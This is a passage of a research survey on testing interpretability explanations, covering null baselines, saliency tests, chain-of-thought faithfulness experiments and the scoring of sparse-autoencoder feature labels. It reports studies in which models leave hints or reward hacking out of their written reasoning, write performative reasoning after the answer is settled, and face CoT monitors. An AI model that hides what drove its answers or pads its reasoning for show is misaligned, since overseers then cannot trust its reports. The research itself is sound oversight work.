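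A correction for multiple comparisons removes those correlations. It does not help when a result is far above chance but a random network would produce it too. The paper therefore proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against a null hypothesis, which here means a specific account of how the result could have arisen without the mechanism the researcher claims to have found. Networks with random weights provide one such account. If a researcher runs the same analysis on N random networks and k of them score at least as high as the trained one, a standard estimate of the p-value is

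p = (1 + k) ÷ (1 + N)

For example, a classifier might read sentiment from a trained model's activations with 80% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. If 30 of 99 random networks also reach 80%, p is 0.31, and the result is poor evidence that the model learned to represent sentiment. If none do, p is 0.01. Even then, if the random networks average 74%, training accounts for only 6 of the 30 percentage points above guessing. The paper reports that this kind of test removed some false discoveries from analyses that read information from activations, and made many of the remaining effects much smaller.

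A result that beats one comparison model may not beat another, so the choice of comparison matters. Heap and colleagues included a model whose weights were random except for its trained word vectors, which helps separate what those vectors contain from what later layers add. Researchers can also use partly trained versions of a model, or scramble the weights of a single block.

### Why passing is not enough

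An explanation of what a model has learned has to pass some version of this test. If the explanation stays the same when every weight is random and the outputs are completely different, it cannot be describing anything that came from training. But passing shows only that the explanation depends on the weights in some way, which can also be true of a false explanation.

A saliency map can pass this check even if it ranks pixels in exactly the wrong order, with the least important scored highest. Reversing both a faithful map and the map from the scrambled model leaves the correlation between them unchanged, so the reversed map passes whenever the faithful one does. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) overlooks this when it takes low similarity after scrambling as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

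Any chain of thought passes this check, because a language model with random weights writes gibberish instead of the original reasoning. Passing therefore doesn't help determine whether the original reasoning was faithful.

Feature labels can pass a check against scrambled weights and still be too vague to use. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand and found that 82% shared their label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features across 18 layers. Even if all 101 labels are accurate and every feature was learned in training, an auditor who reads that a "plural nouns" feature was active does not know which one it was.

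*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls removing these false positives "a low bar". Several incompatible explanations can all score better on the trained network than on a random one. For example, if two units in a network each copy the input, an explanation that names only one of them still predicts the output perfectly. Comparing it with more random networks would not reveal the mistake.

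## Changing the input or the written reasoning

An explanation that passes a check against scrambled weights may still be wrong about what drove a particular output. Researchers can test the explanation more directly by changing whatever it identifies as important. If a saliency map highlights a bird's beak, hiding the beak should lower the model's confidence that the image shows the bird. If a model's written reasoning depends on a calculation, changing a number in the calculation should change the answer.

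### Removing what a saliency map highlights

Deletion and insertion are the most popular tests of this kind for saliency maps. In a deletion test, researchers replace the highest-scoring pixels first, a few at a time, and record how strongly the model still supports its original answer. With a good map, that support falls quickly. An insertion test starts with an empty image and adds the highest-scoring pixels first, so with a good map the support rises quickly.

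A network needs a number at every position, so researchers cannot remove a pixel without replacing it. The replacement, called the baseline, might be black, random noise or the average of nearby pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested more than 15 saliency methods on a photograph classifier and repeated the deletion test with different baselines. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the baseline, so someone could favour a particular method by choosing a baseline that suited it.

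They also proved that this happens in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel's value x by a weight w and adds up the results. Setting a pixel to zero removes wx from the output, whereas adding noise ξ to the pixel changes the output by wξ, whatever x was. Suppose one pixel has weight 2 and value 0.1, and another has weight 1 and value 0.9. Setting them to zero changes the output by 0.2 and 0.9 respectively, so the best map ranks the second pixel higher. Adding the same noise to either pixel changes the output twice as much for the first, so the best map then ranks the first pixel higher. Gradient × input is among the best methods when pixels are set to zero, and the plain gradient is among the best when noise is added.

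Both results are correct. Zeroing a pixel measures how much it contributes compared with a black pixel, and adding noise measures how sensitive the model is to changes in the pixel's value.

Edited images are also unlike the photographs the model learned from. If a classifier becomes less confident about a photograph that is half grey, the grey area may have covered something important, or the classifier may handle strange images badly. Picard and colleagues used the network's internal representations to measure how far each edited image was from the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images that were very unlike the training data, while most of the deletion score came from more familiar ones. The insertion test begins with an image that resembles no photograph, and it gives the best score to whichever map gets the model out of that state fastest. It had seemed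 more reliable than the deletion test because its rankings changed less from one baseline to another.

More realistic edits cause a different problem. Picard and colleagues imagine a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map highlights the snow, but an image generator that fills in the highlighted area will probably paint more snow. The classifier's answer then stays the same, so the faithful map seems to have failed. They instead compute a separate baseline for each model, an image that produces activations close to zero just before the output layer. This removed more information while keeping the images more familiar to the model, though some trade-off between the two remained.

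Researchers can also check how much of an effect comes from the editing itself. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used an image editor to remove one object, such as a backpack, from each of several thousand photographs. As a control, it ran photographs through the same editor with instructions to change nothing. Removing an object shifted the models' answers more than the control did, so editing artefacts alone could not explain the shifts.

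The researchers made these edits to test written explanations. They had eight models answer questions about the photographs and checked whether the explanations mentioned the removed object. A simple score counts a failure only when the answer changes and the explanation omits the object. If removing the object changed the answer in only 5% of cases, a model that never mentioned it would still score 95%. The researchers therefore also measured the correlation between how much the model's answer probabilities shifted and whether its explanation mentioned the object.

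Explanations written after the answer did better by that measure than reasoning written before it, which is surprising because only the earlier text could have influenced the answer. But a person who knew nothing about the model could also guess that a backpack matters to a question about luggage, so mentioning the right object does not show that the explanation drew on the model's own computation.

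### Planting a cue in the question

Hint experiments add information to the input rather than remove it. Suppose researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question about which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere, and it chooses nitrogen. They ask again, but add to the prompt that a Stanford professor with expertise in the subject believes the answer is argon. The model now chooses argon. The professor's opinion is the only thing that changed, so it probably caused the switch. If the model's reasoning discusses the density of argon and never mentions the professor, it leaves out the likely cause of the switch.

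The researchers repeat this with many questions and keep the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. They then calculate:

faithfulness rate = cases where the reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ cases where the hint changed the answer

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added biasing features to prompts, for example by arranging worked examples so that the positions of the answers followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their chains of thought did not mention it.

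Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) extended the experiment to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. They used six types of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so the models were not leaving out the hint to save space. Chen and colleagues also studied reward hacking, where a model learns during training to exploit a flaw in how it earns its reward. When training made models use hints more often to exploit such a flaw, they still acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

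Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download, on 498 exam and graduate-level science questions. The models switched to the hinted wrong answer in 10,276 cases that Young could grade from the text. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint:

| Type of hint | What the prompt claims | Share acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
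| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A tag in the question's data gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | Someone found this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

Individual models' rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size barely predicted its rate. Young tested the 12 models in February and March 2026, so the results do not cover later models, nor do they cover closed models like Claude.

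DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that more explicit hints, an updated version of the model and a different standard of judgement may all have raised the score. Wording could matter a great deal, because models seem more likely to comment on a hint that looks improper. Young cites Cornish and Rogers, who found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that comments on suspicious hints is useful to an overseer, but it may still fail to mention ordinary influences.

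Some of the cases counted as unfaithful may also be accidents. Small changes to a prompt can change a model's answer, and Young compared each hinted run with only one unhinted run. If adding an irrelevant sentence would have moved 2% of answers to the same wrong option, that would account for about 120 cases for each type of hint across 12 models and 498 questions. Those would be 4% of the 3,232 cases for unethical hints but 18% of the 650 for consistency hints. The hint's content would not have influenced these answers, so leaving it out of the reasoning would not be unfaithful. A control with an irrelevant sentence would show how much of the low rate for consistency hints comes from chance.

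### Reasoning and final answers

Many users see only a model's final answer and not the reasoning before it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words connected to the hint, in a slightly larger set of 10,506 cases from the same experiment:

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and final answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
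| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would therefore have missed most of the hints mentioned in the reasoning. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 94.7% of cases for Step-3.5-Flash and 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did not use them in a final answer in any of its 819 cases.

These figures are less precise than they look. The keywords included "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in text unrelated to the hint, and a long chain of thought is more likely to contain accidental matches than a short answer. The prompt also told the models to select exactly one answer and did not ask them to justify it, so a model that answered briefly had not necessarily suppressed what it recognised, although Young describes the models as doing so.

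### How the grader changes the result

Researchers cannot read thousands of chains of thought themselves, so they need an automatic way to decide which ones acknowledge the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. A search for set phrases, such as "the professor suggested", gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%. When three language models also voted on the cases the search had missed, the rate rose to 82.6%. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged every case, the rate was 69.7%.

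The figure for the phrase search is doubtful, because the rates Young reports for each type of hint average about 82%. The other two figures match their breakdowns, and the gap between them is largest for sycophancy, where the combined method classified 97.3% of cases as faithful and Claude classified 53.9%. They disagreed in 885 cases, and the combined method classified the reasoning as faithful in 883 of them.

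Most of this comes from what each method counts as acknowledgement. A model might write, "The professor favours argon, but I'll work it out from the density." The combined method would accept this without asking the three language models, because it matches a phrase. Claude had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint to reach its answer, and this reasoning presents the professor's view as irrelevant. If the professor's view did determine the answer, the reasoning is unfaithful even though it mentions the professor. The question Claude had to answer is therefore closer to what faithfulness means, but it is harder to answer consistently because it requires judging how the argument reads.

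The choice of method can reverse a comparison between models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked as the most faithful of the 12 models under the combined method, with 98.9%, but seventh with Claude as the judge, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third with the same change of method. A developer could make either model look better by choosing which ranking to report. Young recommends reporting the range of results from several methods, along with the exact instructions given to any model used as a judge.

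### Shortening and altering the reasoning

A hint experiment can show that a chain of thought left something out, but not whether the steps it contains affected the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by editing the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

The researchers first cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer straight away. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after five, the last four probably didn't determine it. They also inserted mistakes into the reasoning. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those people own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. The researchers changed 24% to 20% and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which was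 not one of the options, and chose 4.67%, so in this case it was clearly using what it had written.

For each set of questions, Lanham and colleagues combined the results into a score. A score of 0 means that the edits never changed the answer, and higher scores mean that the answer depended more on the text:

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Score for shortening | Score for mistakes |
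|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Easier school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model relied on its written reasoning most for algebra, where it did badly without any. On easy science questions, it gave almost the same answers whatever the reasoning contained. On the logic questions, the reasoning affected the answers without improving them.

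Two more edits tested whether something other than the meaning of the text was helping the model. A long text gives a model more computation before it answers, so the researchers replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to see whether the extra computation alone helped. This did not improve accuracy. They also had a model reword the reasoning, in case the original wording carried information that people would not notice. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the benefit seems to come from the meaning of the reasoning.

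Larger models relied on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight sets of questions, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion. The same happened with addition problems, and every model relied on its reasoning less when the sums were easier. Lanham and colleagues suggest choosing a less capable model when faithful reasoning is important. But a large model may ignore its reasoning because it can answer correctly without it, in which case the test partly measures ability. A follow-up study by another team, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, raised this concern and set out to check whether the effect of size holds for other families of models.

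The shortening test is also a weak detector. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared it with existing labels of faithful and unfaithful reasoning in five datasets. With a Qwen3 model, the test's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.505 to 0.722, where 0.5 is chance. A language model that judged the text did slightly worse on average. The paper's own method, a classifier trained on the model's activations, averaged 0.749. These results are only as reliable as the labels, which are themselves judgements about what the model was doing.

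Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that a low score on their tests does not prove that the written reasoning is false. A model may answer a science question by internally recalling that metals conduct heat and that a spoon is made of metal, and then write down those two facts. Deleting the text would not change the answer, because the model can recall the facts again, but the text would still be an accurate explanation.

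### Making the model forget a step

In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these possibilities by removing the facts from the model as well. They took one step of the reasoning, such as "metals conduct heat", and adjusted some of the model's weights to make that step less likely. They then asked the question again and told the model to answer without writing any reasoning. If the answer changed, they concluded that the model had been relying on what the step stated.

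Their score for a whole chain of thought is 1 if forgetting any single step changes the answer, and 0 otherwise. For individual steps, they measure how far the probability of the original answer falls:

effect of a step = probability of the answer before forgetting it − probability afterwards

The researchers checked whether the adjustment had damaged the models more generally. After forgetting a step, the models gave the same answers as before to at least 94% of a sample of other questions from the same dataset, and their scores on a broad set of exam questions hardly changed.

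In tests of four small models on four sets of questions, between 22% and 71% of the chains of thought counted as faithful. In 12 of the 16 combinations, the share was higher than when the researchers inserted mistakes into the text instead. They regard their figures as a lower bound because a model might have two good reasons for an answer and still give that answer after forgetting one of them, or the method might fail to erase the fact properly.

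The figures could also be too high because some of the steps that Tutek and colleagues erased directly state the answer. Making a model less likely to write "so the answer is B" may well make it less likely to choose B, but this does not show that it used the reasons that came before. A stricter score would leave out such steps. The researchers also checked for damage with randomly chosen questions, which might not reveal harm to knowledge closely related to the erased fact.

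The method only works when the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues treat this agreement as a sign that the reasoning came after the decision. Tutek and colleagues show that the explanation may still be faithful, because it can state the same facts the model uses when it answers directly.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies the forgetting test to chains of thought that failed a hint experiment, and similarly argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a professor's opinion and a fact about argon might both contribute to an answer. Reasoning that mentions only the fact is incomplete, but the fact may still have influenced the answer.

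How strongly a step seemed to support the answer was a poor guide to how much the model depended on it. Tutek and colleagues asked participants to rate how strongly individual steps supported the model's answer, and the ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the measured effects of removing those steps. Excluding steps whose removal had made the original answer more likely raised the correlation to 0.27.

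### Answers settled before the reasoning ends

Reasoning models may write thousands of words, and the answer could become fixed at any point. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for that point in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They stopped each chain of thought at many places and tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways: training a probe (a small classifier) on the model's activations, making the model answer immediately, and having another language model read the text so far and report whether it indicated an answer.

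On exam questions that mostly required recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate almost from the start, long before the reader could find an answer in the text. The researchers call this performative reasoning because the model keeps writing as though it were undecided. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually, which suggests that the model was working out the answer as it wrote.

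Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe and the reader improved during the reasoning. A difference near zero means the text revealed the answer at about the same rate as the model reached it. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the exam questions and only 0.012 on the harder science questions. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.435 on the exam questions and 0.227 on the science questions, so some of its reasoning on hard questions may also have been performative.

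A probe can find information that a model never uses, so its accuracy alone is weak evidence that the answer was settled. The forced answers strengthen the case because the model itself produces them. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% on the exam questions and 30% on the science questions. Accuracy stayed about the same, so much of the remaining text was unnecessary for reaching the answer.

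Written reasoning can be true even if the model didn't need it to reach its answer. Someone who immediately recognises the capital of Australia might still explain how they know it before naming Canberra, and the explanation could be true. Performative reasoning gives a false impression of when the model reached its answer, and often of how confident it was. This can mislead an overseer who takes several paragraphs of deliberation as a sign that the model considered the alternatives.

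Backtracking and sudden realisations in the written reasoning seem to be more informative. Boppana and colleagues found them almost exclusively in responses where the probe also showed large shifts in the model's expected answer. But their tests of whether the two happened at the same moment gave inconsistent results, so a phrase like "wait, that's wrong" is better evidence that the question was difficult for the model than that its expected answer changed at that step.

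A correct answer is not a reliable sign of faithful reasoning either. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) mapped which earlier steps each step logically needs, then measured how much the model relied on other parts of the text. The more it did so, the less faithful they considered the reasoning. By this measure, unfaithful answers were associated with greater uncertainty in the model, but only weakly or inconsistently with correctness.

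### Whether an unmentioned hint matters

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, objects to the conclusions people draw from hint experiments. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) argues that overseers should treat a chain of thought as a scratchpad that a model uses for difficult tasks. A model can understand a hint like "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect the hint to appear on the scratchpad. But planning something complicated, such as sabotage, would probably require the scratchpad and leave evidence there.

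METR tested this with hints that took some work to understand. One was a fictional record of software changes, which gave the answer as the length of a sentence plus 4,002. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B maths problems that the models had failed to solve in ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers instead of multiple-choice options, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the hint rather than guessed.

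METR also relaxed the definition of faithfulness. A chain of thought counted as faithful if it either acknowledged the hint or showed every major step of working it out. For example, a model given the hint "7 + 8 × 2" might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, and then add 7. This passes the relaxed test because it shows the calculation, even though the dream is made up. Among 21,272 chains of thought where the model could not have understood the hint without written reasoning, METR found three that plausibly failed this test. Under the stricter definition, which requires the model to acknowledge the hint, the models were often unfaithful even with complex hints.

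In a separate test, OpenAI's o3 read the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the hint, and judged whether the model that wrote the reasoning had used a hint. It detected 99.3% of the cases where the model had used one and correctly identified 96.2% of the cases where it had not. It did almost as well with simple hints that the models often failed to acknowledge. So even unfaithful reasoning can contain enough information for an overseer to notice that something is wrong.

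The usefulness of such a detector would depend on how common the behaviour is. If models used a hidden hint in 10 of every 1,000 solutions, the detector would catch nearly all 10 but would also flag about 38 solutions that didn't use one, so only about one alarm in five would be correct. That might be acceptable if people can check each alarm, because they would have to check only about 48 solutions instead of all 1,000.

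METR's experiment also favoured the detector in some ways. The models usually ignored the hints, so the researchers wrote an unusual prompt to make them use the hints more often, which may have affected how openly the models wrote about them. When a model solves a very hard maths problem without a valid derivation, the gap is easy to see. It would be much harder to see in a medical recommendation, where a model can write a sound-looking argument for any of several treatments.

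METR's results are strong evidence about behaviour that requires extended reasoning, but many of the influences that worry overseers are simple. A model can react to a clinic's letterhead, an applicant's name or the questioner's opinion without reasoning about it in writing. Hint experiments are narrow, as METR says, but they test this kind of influence.

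## Feature labels tested by prediction

An influence that a model never mentions in its reasoning may still affect its activations. Auditors usually look for it there by searching through labelled features, so the search depends on the labels being accurate. A label implies that the feature should be active on text that fits the label and inactive on other text, and researchers can test that prediction.

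Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI automated this test in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* and applied it to the neurons (single units) of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short label for it. It then used the label to predict the neuron's activity at each token (a word or part of a word) in a set of passages. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activity, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. OpenAI published labels for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 of the labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

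Researchers now use the same procedure for sparse autoencoder features, often with simpler scoring tasks. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes two of them. In detection, a model reads the label and a passage and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model judges whether those tokens activate the feature.

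### One label, several scores

Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 of the million tokens in a collection of text. Its label fits 2,000 tokens, and the feature is active on 400 of these. Precision is the share of tokens fitting the label that activate the feature, which is 400 ÷ 2,000, or 20%. Recall is the share of active tokens that fit the label, which is 400 ÷ 1,000, or 40%. The label is therefore wrong about four out of five tokens that it fits, and it misses more than half of the feature's activity. Other ways of scoring the same label make it look much better:

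| Measure | Result | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 most active tokens | All 20 may fit | What happens on the other 980 active tokens |
| Accuracy on all tokens | 99.8% | A label that fits nothing would score 99.9% |
| Accuracy on equal numbers of active and inactive tokens | About 70% | The 1,600 tokens that fit the label but are inactive |
| Recall | 40% | The same 1,600 tokens; a label that fits everything would score 100% |
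| Precision | 20% | The 600 active tokens that the label misses |

The 70% comes from averaging the label's success on the two groups:

½ × (400 ÷ 1,000) + ½ × (997,400 ÷ 999,000) ≈ 0.70

The 1,600 false matches barely affect this figure because they are only 0.16% of the inactive tokens. A test that used 50 active tokens and 50 random inactive ones would have only about an 8% chance of including any false matches.

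Tests with equal numbers of active and inactive passages are still common. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses four of each for every feature and takes the harmonic mean of the two success rates, which is low if either rate is low. Success rates of 40% and 99.8% would give a score of 57 out of 100, which reflects the label's poor recall but not its poor precision.

Harder inactive examples help test a label's precision. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds passages where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. In the example above, if half of the test's inactive tokens came from the false matches, the label's accuracy would fall from 70% to 45%.

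### Errors behind high scores

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues measured the precision and recall of 300 labels that Bills and colleagues' procedure had scored at 0.8 or higher. To test precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label, put them into sentences, and checked whether the neuron was active. To test recall, they searched a large collection of text for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether they fitted the label.

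The 300 labels were among the best-scoring in the whole set, but their average precision was 0.64 and their average recall was 0.50. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but inactive on "Thursday" in another. Labels with higher original scores did not do better on the new test (the correlation was −0.1). This is partly to be expected, since all the original scores were between 0.8 and 1.

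Huang and colleagues explain how a bad label can get a high score. The original score used ten passages, five with the strongest activity and five chosen at random. Imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The error can show up only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If a fraction p of all passages contain it, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

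With one passage in 1,000, that is about 0.5%, so the label would almost always get a perfect score.

Some of the errors depend on how one reads the label. More than 30% of the labels in OpenAI's dataset contain the phrase "related to", and "pizza and related food items" may or may not include pasta. Huang and colleagues left out sentences they found ambiguous. Their precision figure also weights rare and common phrases equally, so precision on ordinary text could be higher or lower.

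### Meanings that change with the text

The choice of passages also affects the label itself. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, a Google language model. In a collection of questions from Quora, the sentences were about the meaning of particular songs. In Wikipedia passages they were about events on particular dates, and in novels they were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Any one of these collections would have suggested a clear label that did not fit the other two.

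The researchers annotated sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences in each set strongly activated a neuron or were random. Two annotators both found a pattern for 80% of the 25 neurons they examined, but for only 14% of the random sets. On average, each neuron had about 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

They also tried random directions in BERT's activations and found patterns for 82% of them. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close to each other and share a topic. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the activations, so the topic changes from one collection to the next. Some directions did track the same words across collections, so not every apparent meaning was an illusion.

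Label scores are also unstable for sparse autoencoder features, which should be cleaner than single neurons. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored labels for two language models while varying the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the labels, and the labels' wording. Together these choices affected scores more than the autoencoder's design did. When a model predicted activity token by token for Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation in scores, compared with less than 7% for the autoencoder's design.

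This did not show up in the average scores, and Pythia-160M's average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. But for three of the four scoring methods, the ten best features under one random draw overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as expected by chance, or less. A developer might reasonably trust the average for a few hundred features and still be wrong to select individual features by their scores.

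Differences between text collections are not always errors, because a feature might respond to something common in computer code and rare on Wikipedia. But van der Ben and colleagues also found poor agreement between two collections of general web text, where this explanation is less convincing.

### Features with gaps

A label that fits every example may still mislead if the feature is inactive on similar text. An auditor would expect a feature labelled "harmful requests" to activate on nearly all harmful requests. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this kind of reliability without using labels. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those activated the feature.

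The researchers ran the test on features from Google's Gemma 2 2B model. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. With only ten passages per feature, some of the 82 could be due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain the 23. The researchers also had people compare the passages that had failed to activate a feature with the originals, without telling them which were which. These raters judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for real activating passages.

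These gaps affected about 6% of the high-scoring features, so most were reasonably reliable. But the researchers had excluded features that were rare or that needed a long context to activate. This removed almost four-fifths of their sample and may have favoured simple features. They also found that larger autoencoders had less reliable features on average.

Gaps can arise because training rewards an autoencoder for using few features at a time. An autoencoder with one feature for mathematics and another for algebra can use one fewer by leaving the mathematics feature inactive whenever the algebra feature is active. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) gives a stranger example from Gemma-2-9B. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Each label looked accurate by itself, and an expert found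 the problem only by comparing the two features.

### Bad labels and bad features

A poor score can mean that the label is wrong or that the feature has no clear meaning. Kim and colleagues built a tool for telling these cases apart, and three experts used it on a set of 16,384 features. The experts each classified 85 to 106 features by hand after seeing, for each feature, 20 activating passages, labels from three language models, and the labels' scores. A classifier trained on their decisions sorted the rest.

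Depending on the expert, 45% to 51% of the features counted as well explained. Most of the others were "noisy", meaning that their activating passages had nothing evident in common, so better labels would not help.

The researchers also tested a rule that used only score thresholds. On a reference set of 233 features, it identified only 10% of the noisy features and classified 58% of them as well explained. Using the experts' results identified 67% to 87%. One researcher labelled the reference set with help from a language model, and the classifier's decisions agreed with those labels much less than the experts' own decisions did. The estimate that about half of the features are well explained is therefore rough, but the finding that scores fail to flag noisy features is harder to dismiss.

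Testing features without labels is another way to separate bad features from bad labels. Paulo and Belrose showed people five passages, four that activated a feature and one that did not, and asked them to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The participants, who were the researchers themselves, averaged 65% over 56 features, and 78% when the four passages were among those that activated the feature most strongly. People could therefore recognise a pattern in many features, most easily in the strongest examples, which labelling procedures also tend to rely on.

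### One label for many features

Detection scores also don't show whether a label would fit another feature just as well, because detection compares the label with only one feature's activity. If two features are active on the same test passages and have the same label, they must get the same score. McCann found that 101 features share the label "plural nouns". The 722 features McCann examined had only 235 different labels, and on average a label narrowed the possibilities to about seven features.

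The notes that came with the labels sometimes included the missing detail. Some of the features labeled "plural nouns" were active in algebra, and others in scientific writing or in several languages. McCann proposes testing a label on pairs of passages in which one activates the feature and the other activates only a similar feature. A label that fits both passages equally well would score about 50%.

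The collection probably makes the problem look worse than it is. Many of its labels concern singular and plural words, so they overlap more than labels for a random sample of features might. Auditors also usually know which layer a feature comes from, which rules out some of the other candidates. McCann expects labels written by language models to overlap even more, but has not tested this.

### High scores without reading the label

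In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that simple rules could pass some of these tests while ignoring the label. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, stores fuzzing results for passages of 17 tokens. In 91% of the active passages, the strongest activity is on the middle token. Chen's rule answered "yes" whenever the middle token had a mark. Across 500 features, its accuracy was 97.9%, weighting active and inactive passages equally, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read the labels.

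The website had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. If the marks in inactive passages had instead been in random positions, the rule would have scored 88.0%, still slightly better than the language models.

Chen found a different shortcut in OpenAI's data, where the files list each neuron's five most active passages first. A rule that predicted activity throughout those five passages had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activity, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the labels.

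None of this shows that the language models used the shortcuts. GPT-4 did not see the order of the passages, and the models that scored Neuronpedia's labels rarely followed the middle token in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. Chen also found no evidence that shortcuts had changed which features ranked highest, though that test covered only 49 features. But a rule can score 97.9% without the label, so a score of 83.8% is little evidence of how good the label is.

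Shuffling the labels among the features is a useful control, much like scrambling a model's weights. Chen cut new passages at random positions, so the middle token no longer gave a clue, and had a commercial model called Jev predict the features' activity from the labels. Its predictions' correlation with the real activity averaged 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the correct labels contained real information about when features were active.

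### What a feature does to the output

All of these tests concern when a feature is active. OpenAI pointed out in its original announcement that this does not show what the feature does. A neuron that is active on full stops might cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences. The label "full stops" would predict its activity perfectly in both cases, but switching the neuron off would have a different effect in each.

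Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, proved a general version of this point. Let F(x) be a model's output for activations x, and define a second function

G(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

Here x₁ is one observed activation, and ζ is a direction at right angles to every difference between observed activations. The extra term is zero for all the observed activations, so F and G agree on all the data. But pushing the activations along ζ changes G by an additional amount, which could be of any size and either sign. Researchers therefore cannot determine the effect of the push from observations alone, but they can calculate it with gradients if they have the model.

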